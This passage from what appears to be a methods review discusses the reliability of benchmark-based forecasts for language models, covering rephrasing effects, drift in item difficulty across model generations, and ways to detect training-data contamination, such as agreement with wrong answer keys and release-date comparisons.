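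Prompts, wording and the number of answer options are related sources of error. Going from five options to four, for example, raises the guessing floor from 20% to 25%. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tests whether scores on GSM8K, MMLU and hard MATH problems survive rephrasing that keeps the meaning, and cautions that a rephrasing that helps on one problem may not help on another. Such effects can largely cancel out in the total score and still make difficulty estimates for individual problems unreliable. The study relies on language models to write the new versions and judge the answers, and it has not shown that people would agree with them.

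### The missing test across generations

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, calibrates the same questions separately on an older and a newer generation of models and compares the results. This is a serious gap, because every forecast in this field applies item parameters estimated on older models to newer ones.

*The Moving Target* (2026) tested three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between generations by much more than chance would explain, even with stricter scoring or with any one benchmark or model line removed. But scores should change when abilities change, so this does not show that the questions drifted.

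*RIDE* (2025) offers some evidence that item difficulties are invariant. It estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics problems from 35 models, then re-estimated it after adding five more, including Qwen2-72B and GPT-4.1-nano. The order of the problems barely changed, and when only the two weaker models were added, the rank correlation was 1.00. This suggests that small updates to a calibration change the order little, but it is a weak test of invariance because five new models among 40 had little influence on the estimates. Rank correlation also doesn't detect changes in difficulty that leave the order intact.

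A better test would split the models by release date, calibrate the questions on each half, and match the two scales with anchor questions. It needs many models, because even with 50 in each half, all with abilities close to a question's difficulty, the standard error of the difference between the two difficulty estimates is about 0.4, so only shifts larger than about 0.8 would be detectable. Fifty closely related models provide less information than 50 independent ones.

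Even a large sample would leave out the hardest questions, because a forecaster can't usefully estimate their difficulty from older models' failures. The forecaster can only check questions of medium difficulty for drift and allow for at least as much in the others.

### Contamination

Contamination is a particularly damaging kind of item drift. If a model's training data included test questions or their answers, those questions become easier for that model without its ability rising. The effect on a forecast depends on which models had contaminated training data.

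Suppose the largest of the three existing models in the worked example has memorised a random tenth of a large benchmark with the same mix of questions. Its score rises from 49% to 54%, and its estimated ability from 1 to 1.33. The line through the three models becomes steeper, and the forecast for the 10²⁴ FLOP model rises from 64% to 70%. If the new model has seen none of the questions, the forecast is 6 points too high. If it has memorised the same tenth, its expected score is 67%, still below the forecast, because extending the line carries forward a one-off gain as if it were part of the trend.

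Questions with wrong answer keys can reveal a contaminated model, because knowing the subject doesn't help a model match a wrong key. Land and Bikel checked how often each model agreed with the keys that their method had flagged as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores highly on a public leaderboard, agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the questions among its 40 million training examples, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, and the answers alone can't show which. Either way, its high score would be a poor guide to a similar model's performance on new questions. The check works only if a benchmark has enough known errors, and a result from one unusual model doesn't establish a general pattern among reward models.

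*Prescriptive Scaling* also uses release dates to check whether models trained on test questions. It compares models' scores on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025, with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released before the competition can't have trained on its questions. If later models did, they should score higher on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. In a sample of 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

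That result does not rule out modest contamination. Every model in the comparison came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have seen those problems, and inflated MATH-500 scores would make an inflated AIME score harder to notice. A significant difference would not have proved contamination either, because newer models might have improved more on competition problems. Before fitting the relationship between ability and compute, a forecaster can estimate each model's ability separately from questions published before and after its training data was collected. If the older questions give noticeably higher estimates than the newer ones for the largest models but not for the smaller ones, the fitted slope is probably too steep.
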